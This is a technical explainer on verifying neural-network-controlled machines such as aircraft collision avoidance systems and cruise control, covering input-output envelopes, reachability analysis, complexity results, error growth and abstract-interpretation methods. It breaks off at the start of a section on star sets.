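# Input-output envelopes for verifying systems controlled by neural networks

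## What an input-output envelope is and what it proves

An input-output envelope takes the place of a neural network in a safety proof. It is a list of input regions, each paired with a set that contains every output the network can produce in that region. Engineers use envelopes to verify machines that a neural network controls, such as aircraft, cars and robots, because an envelope is much easier to reason about over a long stretch of operation than the network itself. If the machine stays safe whichever output it receives from the set for its current input, it also stays safe with the network.

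Aircraft collision avoidance shows why such a proof is useful. The decision logic of ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft, is a numeric table too large for the memory of certified avionics. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) trained nine small networks to replace a similar table in an open-source system modelled on ACAS X. This cut storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes, and the networks issued the correct advisory 94.9 percent of the time. That accuracy figure cannot establish whether the other 5.1 percent of advisories can bring two aircraft together, because the outcome depends on how the aircraft move and which advisories follow during the rest of the encounter.

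### The closed loop

The *plant* is the physical system under control. In discrete time a difference equation describes it:

x⁺ = f(x, u)

Here x is the state (position, speed, heading and so on), u is the control input, and x⁺ is the state one step later. The controller takes x and returns u = N(x). The plant and controller together form the *closed loop*, x⁺ = f(x, N(x)). At each step, the network's output changes the plant's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input.

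Physical plants move continuously, so a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, u), describes them naturally. A digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant until the next reading, which is called a zero-order hold. A *control step* is one reading and the hold that follows it. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) compute two sets for each control step. One contains the states possible at the end of the step, and the other contains all states the plant can pass through during it. The second set matters because a car can be clear of a post at two consecutive readings but hit it in between.

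Most of these controllers are feed-forward networks, in which data passes through a series of layers without looping back. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies an activation function to each entry, usually the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(0, z). The output layer has no activation function. A relu network N is piecewise linear, meaning that N is a single linear function of x plus a constant wherever the same hidden units are active.

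To state a safety question one also needs a *start set* X₀, holding every state in which operation may begin, and an *unsafe set* U. In the aircraft case U contains the near midair collisions, with less than 100 feet of vertical and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation. The *reachable set* R_t holds all states the closed loop can be in after t steps:

R₀ = X₀, and R_{t+1} = { f(x, N(x)) : x in R_t }

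The loop is safe if no R_t intersects U. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) also allow a bounded disturbance at every step and an unsafe set that changes over time, and they require every trajectory to enter a goal set. Their definition covers a fixed number of steps. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object that time-limited guarantees, which typically cover only seconds, are often too weak for real use, since a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is.

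As a running example, take the following one-dimensional system:

- plant: x⁺ = x + 0.5u
- controller: u = −relu(x) + relu(−x)
- start set: [−1, 1]

The controller is a network with one hidden layer of two units. When x is positive, relu(x) equals x and relu(−x) equals zero, so u = −x. When x is negative, relu(x) equals zero and relu(−x) equals −x, so again u = −x. The closed loop is therefore x⁺ = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so the state halves at every control step. After t steps the reachable set is exactly [−2⁻ᵗ, 2⁻ᵗ]. The state never leaves [−1, 1], so the loop is safe for any unsafe set outside that interval. This exact result is a standard for judging methods. If an analysis returns a wider interval after t steps, the analysis introduced the extra width.

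### Why simulation leaves gaps

A simulation follows one trajectory from one starting point. Even the interval [−1, 1] contains infinitely many starting points, so any finite number of simulations leaves most of them untested. In the running example, a line of algebra covers them all at once, but a trained network with thousands of weights has no such shortcut. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, point out that a small change in a network's input can produce a comparatively large change in its output, and that such disturbances can accumulate in a feedback loop. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, hold that empirical testing alone cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical uses require.

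An experiment with a toy problem illustrates how sampling can fail. In the mountain car problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to climb one of them. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, divided the car's positions and velocities into 341,523 cells and looked for every action (push left, push right, no push) that the network could take in each cell. With 100 random samples per cell, about 34 million in all, they missed one action in one cell. ReluVal, a verification tool that bounds a network's output over a whole region, returned the complete list in less than half the time. Even one omission among the 344,127 cell-action pairs would invalidate a proof, because the proof would ignore every trajectory that takes that action in that cell.

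Samples can support a proof only when combined with a bound on how much the output can change between neighbouring samples, and such a bound is already an envelope.

### The envelope and the soundness argument

Divide the controller's inputs into regions. An *input-output envelope* E assigns to every region c a set of outputs E(c) such that

N(x) is in E(c) for every x in c.

Julian and Kochenderfer use this definition for two kinds of controller. If the network chooses from a few options, such as the nine advisories of the collision avoidance system, E(c) is the set of options it can choose at some point in c. If the network returns n real numbers, E(c) is a polytope, a flat-sided body in n dimensions. The tools that compute these sets use abstract interpretation or related methods, which propagate a whole region through the network at once.

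E(c) must contain every real output of the network, but it may also contain outputs that the network never produces. A method that follows this rule is *sound*, and a set that contains the true set and possibly more is an *over-approximation* of the true set.

A useful envelope is coarse enough to analyse and tight enough for the plant to stay safe, but the definition guarantees neither. If E(c) contains every conceivable output, containment holds trivially. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of aircraft that land by camera, notes that a large enough over-approximation will always fit the component but may be useless for proving the whole system correct. At the other extreme, E could return only the exact output N(x) for each single state x. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) considers this choice for a camera-based system and sets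 it aside because it merely restates the original component and is no easier to understand or to prove safe.

Now put E in the place of N. In this envelope loop, whenever the state x lies in region c, the control input may be any element of E(c), with a fresh and free choice at every step. The real loop has one trajectory from each start, apart from disturbances; the envelope loop usually has a great many. The proof that safety carries over takes three lines:

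1. Take any trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, … of the real loop, so that x_{t+1} = f(x_t, N(x_t)) at every step.
2. Each x_t lies in some region c, and N(x_t) is in E(c). The same sequence of states is therefore also a trajectory of the envelope loop.
3. If no trajectory of the envelope loop enters U, this one does not enter U either.

The proof does not depend on the network's size, how it was trained, or whether it performs well. If engineers retrain the network and its outputs still lie in the sets E(c), the same proof applies to the new network.

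The argument needs regions that cover every state the loop can visit, though they can also include states it never visits. *Refining Perception Contracts* reports that in the landing studies, a very crude over-approximation of the reachable states was enough to begin with, and the resulting envelope could then support much stronger requirements. The plant function f, with whatever uncertainty it includes, must also cover what the physical system does. For example, the collision avoidance proofs assume that pilots' accelerations stay within stated bounds. The proof still held when Julian and Kochenderfer widened those bounds by 5 feet per second squared, but failed when they widened them by 6.

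### Spurious counterexamples

The converse does not hold, because the envelope loop can reach the unsafe set even when the real system cannot. At some step, the envelope loop's trajectory may use an output that E(c) contains but that the network does not produce in that state. The real system then cannot follow the trajectory, and the violation is a *spurious counterexample*.

The term is older than the verification of neural networks. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) used it for checking hardware designs and illustrated it with a traffic light. The light cycles through red, green and yellow, and the task is to prove that it always comes back to red. A simplified model merges green and yellow into one state called "go". Since green leads to yellow, "go" can lead to "go", so the model can stay in that state forever, which the real light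 cannot do. This happens only because the merged state doesn't distinguish green from yellow.

Grouping states into regions loses information in the same way. Even if E(c) contains only outputs that the network produces somewhere in c, the envelope loop may combine a state on the left edge of c with the output for a state on the right edge. According to Jafarpour and colleagues, methods that feed the network's full output range into the plant treat the controller as an adversary, so they fail to prove safety in cases where the controller's reaction to the state is what keeps the system safe.

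Julian and Kochenderfer met such a failure when they tried to verify a turning version of their collision avoidance system with both aircraft flying at the same speed. Over-approximation let the intruder get closer than it really could, and after enough steps the analysis reached a collision. In the mountain car problem, they added a random disturbance to the car's push and could prove that the car always reaches the goal for disturbances up to a quarter of a full push. In 10,000 simulated runs with the disturbance always working against the car, it reached the goal for disturbances up to half a full push. Whether it always does so for disturbances between a quarter and a half remains unproven. They attribute part of the gap between the two limits to over-approximation and expect smaller cells to narrow it.

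Designers usually check a counterexample against the real system. If the violation is real, they have found a fault. If it is spurious, they can refine the model where it is inaccurate. Clarke and colleagues automated this cycle by splitting the merged state at which the spurious trajectory departs from real behaviour, then running the check again. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches and 10,000 lines of code, they found a real but subtle error after three refinements.

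Refinement cannot always determine whether a system is safe. Kresse and colleagues stress that a controller without a certificate need not be unsafe. They also recall a 1995 result that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches, so no algorithm can return a correct yes or no for every system of that class. Over-approximation works within this limit by allowing "don't know" as an answer while keeping every "safe" answer reliable.

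### From the network to the plant, or from the plant to the network

The soundness argument rests on containment, which means that the network's outputs lie in the envelope, and safety, which means that the plant avoids the unsafe set for every choice the envelope allows. Either can be established first, and this has led to two ways of working.

Most of the work described so far starts from the network. A verification tool computes E(c) for each region c, so E(c) contains the network's outputs there by construction. The test then checks that outputs from E(c), applied step after step, never drive the plant into U. If the test fails, the counterexample may be spurious, and dividing the inputs more finely may remove it.

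Teuber and colleagues start with the physical system, before considering any network. In one of their examples, a car follows another that drives at constant speed, and the controller sets the following car's acceleration. They first specify which accelerations are permitted in each state. Full braking is always permitted, while other accelerations are permitted only when the distance and relative speed satisfy certain inequalities. They then prove that a controller that chooses only permitted accelerations never causes a crash, however long the trip. Such a set of permitted actions is called a *control envelope*. A network is therefore safe if its outputs always stay within the envelope, which still has to be checked.

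That test is an *open-loop query*, a check of whether the network, considered alone, can produce an output in a given set from an input in a given region. Open-loop queries by themselves prove little about a moving machine. Researchers had earlier confirmed that a prototype collision avoidance network advises a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left, but Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks that do not guarantee safety over time. The query proves more when combined with a control envelope, because the proof about the plant already covers behavior over time. A failed query yields an input at which the network leaves the permitted set, but a crash need not follow, since the envelope may be stricter than necessary or the car may never reach that state.

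*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* builds an envelope for a camera and its network, and uses what can already be proved about the same vehicle with perfect measurements to decide where the envelope may be wide. An envelope for a perception component is called a *perception contract*. As *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) summarises the definition, the contract must over-approximate the real component, and the closed loop with the contract in place must stay within a given set of safe states. Such contracts have supported proofs for lane keeping and automated landing.

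Other groups use different terms for much the same object. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, use an *abstraction* of the controller, which is a set of linear models with added noise. Jafarpour and colleagues take the term *inclusion function* from interval arithmetic, for a pair of functions that return a lower and an upper bound on the output for any box of inputs. Julian and Kochenderfer call the network *over-approximated*. Each of these must cover every output the network can produce, or the proof is invalid. A control envelope instead lists the outputs that are permitted, and it may omit some that a particular network produces. The proof about the plant then still holds, but it does not apply to that network.

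## Why analysing the network itself becomes hard over many steps

The soundness argument also works without an envelope, if one can check directly whether any trajectory of the system with the real network enters the unsafe set. Existing tools can often do this for a single control step and a modest network. Over many steps, an exact check becomes much larger because it must include a copy of the network for every step. Replacing the set of possible states with a simpler set after each step keeps the check small, but it adds an error that later steps can magnify.

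### One evaluation of the network

Each hidden unit of a ReLU network is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. For a fixed on/off pattern, the network is linear, so an open-loop query reduces to a list of linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming solves such a list in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the list's length.

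The number of lists makes the analysis hard. A network with n hidden units has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and each gives a different list. The controller in the running example has two hidden units and so four conceivable patterns, but apart from x = 0 it uses only two, one for positive states and one for negative states. In a large network, a solver has to calculate which patterns cannot occur.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) analysed prototype collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, enough for about 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns. They report that general-purpose solvers, which split the problem into cases pattern by pattern, run into this exponential growth and can handle only very small networks.

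They also proved that the query is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class: a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for all, and nobody knows such an algorithm. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three variables or negated variables joined by "or". The problem is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues translate any such formula into a network and a query:

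- Each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
- A negated variable becomes 1 − x.
- A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes y = 1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This equals 0 if all three entries are 0, and exactly 1 if one, two or three of them are 1.
- The output unit adds up the values of all m clauses, and the query asks whether the output can equal m.

The answer is yes exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so a fast method for answering network queries would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

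*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) closed gaps in the original proof. A query can restrict an input to the interval [0, 1] but not to the two values 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues added a few units meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that other values pass this test too, and replaced it with relu(½ − x) + relu(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues had also used the input that produces the forbidden output as the certificate, but a real number may need very many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern, which takes one bit per unit and which linear programming can check. Queries therefore take only polynomial time if the number of relu units stays below a fixed limit.

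The problem stays hard even when the network is shallow or narrow. Sälzer and Lange proved that it is NP-hard for networks with just one layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a reduction from 3-SAT in which a single input number encodes the whole truth assignment, using the base-4 digit 1 for true and 3 for false. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved NP-completeness in *Iterated Narrow Networks* for networks with at most four units per layer, even when the input region is a box.

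These are worst-case results, and trained networks can be easier. The Reluplex algorithm splits on a unit only when it has to. Katz and colleagues used it to prove several properties of the 300-unit networks, including that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Units that stay on, or stay off, across the whole input region need no split. According to Bournez and colleagues, the number of remaining units determines how much computation exact solvers need in practice. Small regions tend to leave fewer of these units.

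### One copy per control step

To ask an exact question about T control steps, one *unrolls* the loop, writing out every step as its own set of constraints:

- x₀ is in X₀
- u_t = N(x_t) and x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), for t = 0, …, T − 1
- x_T is in U

Any solution is a real trajectory that is in the unsafe set at step T. If no solution exists for any step up to the horizon, the loop is safe for that long. The network N appears T times, with the same weights in every copy, but each copy needs its own variables because a unit that is on at one step may be off at the next.

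A cruise-control benchmark shows how fast the number of on/off patterns grows. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. The car in front suddenly slows down, and the car behind has to keep a safe distance for the next 5 seconds. Its controller has five layers of 20 neurons and acts every 0.1 seconds, so the unrolled problem has 50 control steps of 100 neurons each, or 5,000 neurons. These can have up to 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ on/off patterns, a number with about 1,500 digits. Checking 10 seconds instead of 5 squares this maximum.

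The plant also adds constraints. Air drag in the benchmark depends on the square of the speed, which no linear constraint can express exactly. In *OVERT*, Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) enclose each nonlinear function in the plant between two piecewise-linear bounds before they unroll the loop. They then pass the unrolled system to a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. These variables can encode whether each relu unit is on or off. The method therefore represents the network exactly but over-approximates the plant.

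As with a single evaluation, the number of conceivable patterns is an upper limit on the number that matter. Ten copies of the running example's controller have 20 units and 1,048,576 conceivable patterns, but only two matter because a positive state stays positive and a negative state stays negative. This reasoning doesn't apply to a trained controller that steers back and forth.

Bournez and colleagues worked out how the difficulty depends on the time limit. They apply one fixed network of width four repeatedly to its own output and ask whether the state can reach a target within T steps. If the problem statement has to be at least T symbols long, the question is NP-complete, as it is for one large network. If T is written in binary, a limit of a million steps needs only 20 digits, and the question becomes complete for NEXP, the counterpart of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time.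 NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP. Without a time limit, the question is undecidable.

### Exact answers without a time limit

The undecidability result that Kresse and colleagues recall concerns hybrid systems in general, so the undecidability could come from the plant's physics. But *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that even when the next state is simply the control input, x⁺ = u, no algorithm can decide for every ReLU controller whether the loop ever reaches a target set.

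Schilling and Zimmermann's proof makes the controlled system simulate a two-counter machine, a simple program with two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line of the program adds one to a counter, subtracts one, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. The state of the plant is three numbers, the current line and the two counters. For each line, the controller has a small group of relu units that carries out the instruction if the line number matches and otherwise leaves the state alone. Each control step then executes one instruction, and the target set contains the states at the stop line. A general method for deciding reachability could therefore tell, for every two-counter machine, whether it ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

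No algorithm can confirm for every safe system that the loop never reaches the target, even when the network has only three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, and the start set is a single state. If the loop does reach the target, simulating from that state will find it. For a class of plants that includes common models of adaptive cruise control, Schilling and Zimmermann also give a procedure that handles whole start sets. It eventually finds every real violation, but it can run forever on a safe system.

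The counters can grow without limit, unlike the speed of a car, but Bournez and colleagues obtain undecidability even with all four state variables confined to the interval [0, 1]. Their network stores a computer's memory in the digits of a state variable and multiplies that variable by four to read the next digit. This requires exact arithmetic, because an error of size ε grows to about 4ᵏε after k multiplications. They leave open the case of loops that never push nearby states further apart, which they expect to be easier. The running example is such a loop. Their construction relies on pushing nearby states apart, which also causes trouble for approximate methods.

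### Error that accumulates between steps

Many tools avoid unrolling by analysing one control step at a time. They start from a box of states, compute a box that contains every state possible one step later, and start the next step from that box. Covering T steps then means analysing a single copy of the network T times, so the cost grows only in proportion to T if the boxes are similarly hard to analyse. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, note that computing the tightest box is intractable even for a single step, because it requires optimising over the network, so they compute an outer bound on it.

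Each box usually contains some states that the loop cannot reach. At the next step, the analysis moves these states forward along with the reachable ones and draws a new box around the result. The growth caused by this repeated enclosing is called the *wrapping effect*.

If a system rotates every state by 45° about the origin at each step, the square with corners at (±1, ±1) turns so that its corner (1, 1) moves to (0, √2). The smallest upright box around the rotated square is therefore √2 times as wide as the original. The next step rotates this larger box and encloses the result in another upright box. After ten steps, the box is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as wide as the original square. The true set has turned by 450°, or one and a quarter turns, so it coincides with the original square and all of the growth comes from the boxes.

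*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calculates, for recurrent layers in sequence models, that a rotation by angle θ enlarges the box by a factor of |cos θ| + |sin θ| per step. This factor is largest at 45° and equals 1 at multiples of 90°. The paper also shows that boxes can diverge even when the true system contracts. In its example, each step rotates the state by 45°, shrinks it to about 85 percent of its length and adds an input of size at most ε. The true state stays within about 4.7ε of the centre, but the boxes grow by a factor approaching 1.2 per step and extend more than 22,000ε in each direction after 50 steps.

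Rotations of this kind are common in physical plants, because a swinging or bouncing object traces loops when its velocity is plotted against its position. One of the competition benchmarks is a cart on a spring whose controller acts once per second. Apart from a small term for a weight swinging inside the cart, its position and velocity rotate by one radian (about 57°) per control step. Boxing them at each step would widen the box by a factor of 1.38. The cart has to stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. The start set is 0.1 wide in both variables, so the box would be wider than the safe range after 12 seconds.

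The problem arises even with a single start state, because computers round numbers. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding by storing a lower and an upper bound for every value, and these intervals widen in the same way. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023), enclosing one trajectory of 1,000 steps required at least 163 bits of precision, compared with the 53 bits of ordinary double-precision numbers.

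*POLAR-Express* (2023) explains that if every step is linear, a tool can multiply the matrices of several steps together and enclose the result in a box only once, at the end. For nonlinear systems, the leftover error terms still suffer from the wrapping effect.

### How fast the error grows

A simple recursion describes the growth. Let w be the width of the current box, L the factor by which one step of the analysis stretches it, and ε the width that the analysis adds at each step, for example because its bounds on the network are loose:

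w⁺ = Lw + ε

Starting from width w₀, the width after T steps is

w_T = Lᵀw₀ + ε(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

when L is not 1, and w₀ + Tε when it is. With ε = 0.01 and a single start state, so that w₀ = 0, the widths are:

| Stretching per step | Width after 10 steps | Width after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0.5 (true rate of the running example) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| L = 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| L = 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |
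| L = √2 (45° rotation, boxed at every step) | 0.75 | about 810,000 |

When L < 1, the width settles at ε/(1 − L), however long the system runs. When L > 1, the width grows exponentially, and better bounds on the network help only a little. With L = 1.1, halving ε halves the final width, but the box reaches its original final width only about seven steps later.

*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) proves a bound of this kind for an interval method. It traces the exponential growth to the expansion rate of the closed loop (corresponding to L), the width of the starting box (w₀), and the approximation error of the tool that bounds the network (ε).

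L depends on the analysis as well as on the real system. The running example halves every distance. But an analysis that combines every state in the box with every output possible anywhere in the box doesn't track which output belongs to which state, so it stretches the box by a factor of 1.5.

Splitting the start set into smaller boxes reduces w₀ and often tightens the bounds on the network. Sidrane and colleagues point out that splitting scales poorly with the number of state variables. The cruise-control benchmark has six, so cutting each range into ten parts produces a million boxes.

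### What an envelope changes

The computing time of exact methods therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case, while the error of step-by-step methods grows exponentially whenever L exceeds 1. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off among existing tools. Methods that encode the plant and the network as one combinatorial problem are more precise but need much more computation. Methods that propagate sets of states through the loop can handle more state variables but lose precision.

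An envelope removes the network's internals from the step-by-step analysis. If engineers divide the cruise controller's inputs into a million cells and compute E(c) for each one, they face a million separate queries, each involving 100 neurons, whether the drive lasts 5 seconds or an hour. Even trying every on/off pattern in every cell would mean about 10³⁶ cases, compared with about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ for the unrolled 5-second problem. Tools that bound the output instead of computing its exact range avoid most of this enumeration. Once the envelope exists, analysing each control step requires only the sets E(c) and the plant.

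Error still grows with an envelope, because the plant stretches and rotates sets and the boxes around them include extra states. The surplus outputs in E(c) also add to ε at every step. How tight the envelope must be therefore depends heavily on L and on the horizon. For the box to stay narrower than 1 for 50 steps from a single start state, the width added per step can be at most about 0.00086 when L = 1.1 and 0.5 when L = 0.5.

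## Bounding a network's output on a region by abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation computes the output set E(c) by passing a description of the region c through the network, one operation at a time. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s for ordinary programs, and many current tools use it to bound neural network outputs.

### Computing with descriptions of sets

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented the method as a unified approach to program analyses that had seemed unrelated. For example, an analysis might track only the sign of each variable in a program. It can always determine the sign of a product from the signs of its factors. But the sum of a positive and a negative number can have either sign, so the analysis must record the sign as "unknown".

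An *abstract domain* consists of:

- a family of finite descriptions, such as pairs of numbers (l, u)
- a meaning for each description a, which is a set γ(a) of ordinary values (for the pair (l, u), the interval from l to u)
- for every operation f in the program, a version f♯ that turns one description into another

The abstract version f♯ of an operation f is sound if f(x) is in γ(f♯(a)) for every x in γ(a), where γ(a) is the set of concrete values that a represents. Soundness carries over from single operations to whole programs. If the next operation g also has a sound abstract version g♯, then g(f(x)) is in γ(g♯(f♯(a))) for every x in γ(a).

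Precision does not carry over from individual steps to the whole program. In the program y = x, z = x − y, with x between 0 and 1, z is always 0. An interval analysis records only that x and y both lie in [0, 1], so it returns [−1, 1] for z, even though each step is exact.

Cousot and Cousot (2014), in *Abstract Interpretation*, list uses of the technique from type inference to model checking. Programs with loops need additional methods, and the 1977 paper includes some that approximate infinite sequences in finitely many steps. A feed-forward network has no loops, so one pass through its layers is enough. *Abstract Interpretation*, an introduction on the website of the École normale supérieure in Paris, notes that undecidability rules out complete verification tools for programs in general. Complete tools do exist for a single evaluation of a ReLU network, because the network has only finitely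 many on/off patterns.

AI², by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), was an early application of abstract interpretation to neural networks. It treats a network as a program made of matrix multiplications, relu operations and, in image networks, max-pooling, and supplies a sound abstract version of each. To compute an envelope, one passes a description of the region c through every layer. The envelope E(c) is the set of outputs that the final description represents, and its tightness depends on the abstract domain.

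### Intervals

The simplest domain stores a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network. For a linear layer y = Wx + b and a box with centre m and radius r (one radius per input), the new box has

centre Wm + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The relu function never decreases, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [relu(l), relu(u)]. Each layer takes two matrix-vector products instead of one, so bounding a region costs about as much as two ordinary evaluations of the network. According to Xie and Alanwar, most certified training, which trains networks to be easy to verify, relies on this *interval bound propagation*.

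The function relu(x) + relu(−x) equals |x|, so its exact range for x in [−1, 1] is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds each term by [0, 1] and therefore the sum by [0, 2], although the sum could reach 2 only if x were both 1 and −1. The running controller N(x) = −relu(x) + relu(−x) has the same two hidden units, and interval arithmetic gives −[0, 1] + [0, 1] = [−1, 1], which is its exact range. This interval is still a weak description of the controller because it doesn't show that the output is negative when x is positive.

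Xie and Alanwar give an exact formula for the precision lost in a chain of linear steps. If W₁ and then W₂ act on a box of radius r, the smallest box around the true result has radius |W₂W₁|r, while interval arithmetic gives |W₂||W₁|r. The two radii are equal when all weights are nonnegative, but interval arithmetic gives a larger one when positive and negative terms cancel in the product W₂W₁, because it takes absolute values before multiplying.

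The bound also depends on how a formula is written. Jafarpour and colleagues compare (x₁ + x₂)² with x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² for inputs between −1 and 1. The compact form gives [0, 4], which is exact. In the expanded form, the three terms lie in [0, 1], [−2, 2] and [0, 1], which add up to [−2, 4] and so include negative values that a square cannot take.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of where each number came from. It consists of a centre m and vectors g₁, …, g_k, the *generators*, each with its own variable:

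{ m + ε₁g₁ + … + ε_k g_k : every ε_i between −1 and 1 }

If two numbers in the network depend on the same input, the same ε_i appears in both, so opposite contributions cancel when the network adds them. In the program z = x − y above, x and y are both 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, so z is exactly 0. A linear layer maps the centre m to Wm + b and each generator g_i to Wg_i, with no loss of precision.

The relu operation needs an approximation. Let l and u be the bounds on a hidden unit's input z (u is a bound here, not the control input). If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the unit is always on or always off and needs no approximation. When l < 0 < u the unit is *unstable*, and the rule is

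relu(z) = λz + μ ± μ, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The formula describes a band between two parallel lines of slope λ. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u) and lies above relu on the whole interval because relu is convex. The lower line, λz, lies below relu because λ is between 0 and 1. The vertical distance between the lines is −λl = 2μ, so the band's midline is λz + μ, and the term ±μ becomes a new generator with a fresh variable.

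For x in [−1, 1], write x = ε₁. Both hidden units have l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25:

- relu(x) = 0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂
- relu(−x) = −0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₃

In the sum, ε₁ cancels, leaving 0.5 + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃, which has the true range, [0, 1]. For the controller, subtracting the first line from the second gives −ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃, or −x ± 0.5. This keeps the downward slope that the intervals lost, but its range over the whole region is [−1.5, 1.5], wider than the intervals' [−1, 1]. Neither domain is always tighter, so an analysis can run both and intersect their bounds.

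Similar bands exist for smooth activation functions. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, list the rule for tanh, which sets the band's slope to the smaller of tanh's slopes at the two ends of the input interval. On [−1, 1], the band is 0.42z ± 0.34. Their own method replaces the band's straight midline with a parabola.

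The amount of computation grows with the number of generators, because each layer multiplies its weight matrix by every generator. Each unstable unit adds a generator, so a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden units can end up with 305, and its last layers then take about 300 times as much computation as in an ordinary evaluation. Tools keep the number down by merging small generators into a box, which again loses some of the shared dependence.

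### Linear bounds carried backwards

Zonotopes use the same slope for the upper and lower edge of the band. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) let the two slopes differ. For an unstable unit,

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ λ(z − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

These methods start at the output and work back to the input. Suppose the output is F = c₁relu(z₁) + c₂relu(z₂) + …, and the analysis needs a lower bound. Where c_j is positive, it replaces relu(z_j) with its lower line, and where c_j is negative, with its upper line. The result is linear in the z_j. Each z_j is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so the analysis substitutes that function, collects terms, and repeats the replacement one layer further back. Contributions that cancel do so before any number enters the calculation. At the input, the analysis has a bound

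F(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + a_n x_n + b,

and its minimum over a box is easy to find: take the lower end of x_i where a_i is positive and the upper end where it is negative.

For relu(x) + relu(−x) on [−1, 1], the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. With α = 0 the lower lines are both 0, so the result is again [0, 1]. For the controller the outcome depends on α:

- With α = 0, N(x) lies in −0.5x ± 0.5, whose range is exactly [−1, 1].
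- With α = 0.5, N(x) lies in −x ± 0.5, the same band as the zonotope's.
- With α = 1, N(x) lies in −1.5x ± 0.5, whose range is [−2, 2].

All three are sound, so a tool can adjust α to look for a tighter bound. DeepPoly uses a simple rule to set α to 0 or 1 for each unit. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves them in the direction that tightens the bound fastest.

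Li and colleagues liken the procedure to backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients when a network learns, and report a similar running time for one pass. Because λ depends on l and u, the analysis first needs bounds on every hidden unit's input. Running the same procedure from each hidden unit gives the tightest bounds but takes roughly one backward pass per unit, though graphics processors can run many of these passes at once. The method works for any operation that has linear bounds. Li and colleagues give such bounds for multiplication and the sine function, among others, so the method can also handle formulas from the plant.

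### Star sets

A star set generalises the zonotope by allowing arbitrary linear constraints on the variables:

{ m + a₁v₁ + … + a_k v_k : Pa ≤ q }

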